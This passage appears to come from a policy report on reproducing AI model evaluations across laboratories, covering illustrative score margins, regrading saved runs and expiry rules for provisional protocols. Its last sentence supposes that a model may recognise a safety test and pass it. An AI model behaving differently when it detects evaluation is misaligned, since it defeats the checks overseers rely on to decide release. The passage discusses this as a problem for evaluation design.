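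People could use the provisional scores for clear cases. In the invented first round with four laboratories, the reproducibility standard deviation was 4.6 points, so 95% of single-laboratory scores would fall within about nine points (1.96 × 4.6) of the average across laboratories. If the threshold were 50%, a regulator could act on a score of 65% from one laboratory, but should ask for more tests before acting on 54%. In the second round, after the laboratories had clarified the instructions, the margin fell to about 2.3 points, and the regulator could have acted on a score of 54%.

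Those margins do not allow for errors that all the laboratories share, and an estimate from only four laboratories is rough, so a cautious regulator would use a wider margin at first. There is no estimate until the first round is complete, so the organisers should run that round before anyone attaches legal consequences to a score.

If laboratories keep every reply and every change a model made to the software, as the Network recommends, they can later apply a corrected grader to old runs without testing the models again. To correct a token budget or a scaffold, they would have to rerun the old models, because nobody knows what those models would have done with more tokens or different tools.

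An expiry date works only if it is enforced. The organisers could stop publishing scores from the expired version, and regulators could stop accepting them. If the trial ran late, the organisers could allow one six-month extension and publish the reason. Without such a limit, they might renew an untested protocol year after year, because renewing it is easier than finishing the trial.

A provisional safety evaluation needs a stricter rule. Regulators could act on a serious failure if a second laboratory has confirmed it, but they should not treat a pass as permission for release, because the model may have recognised the test.
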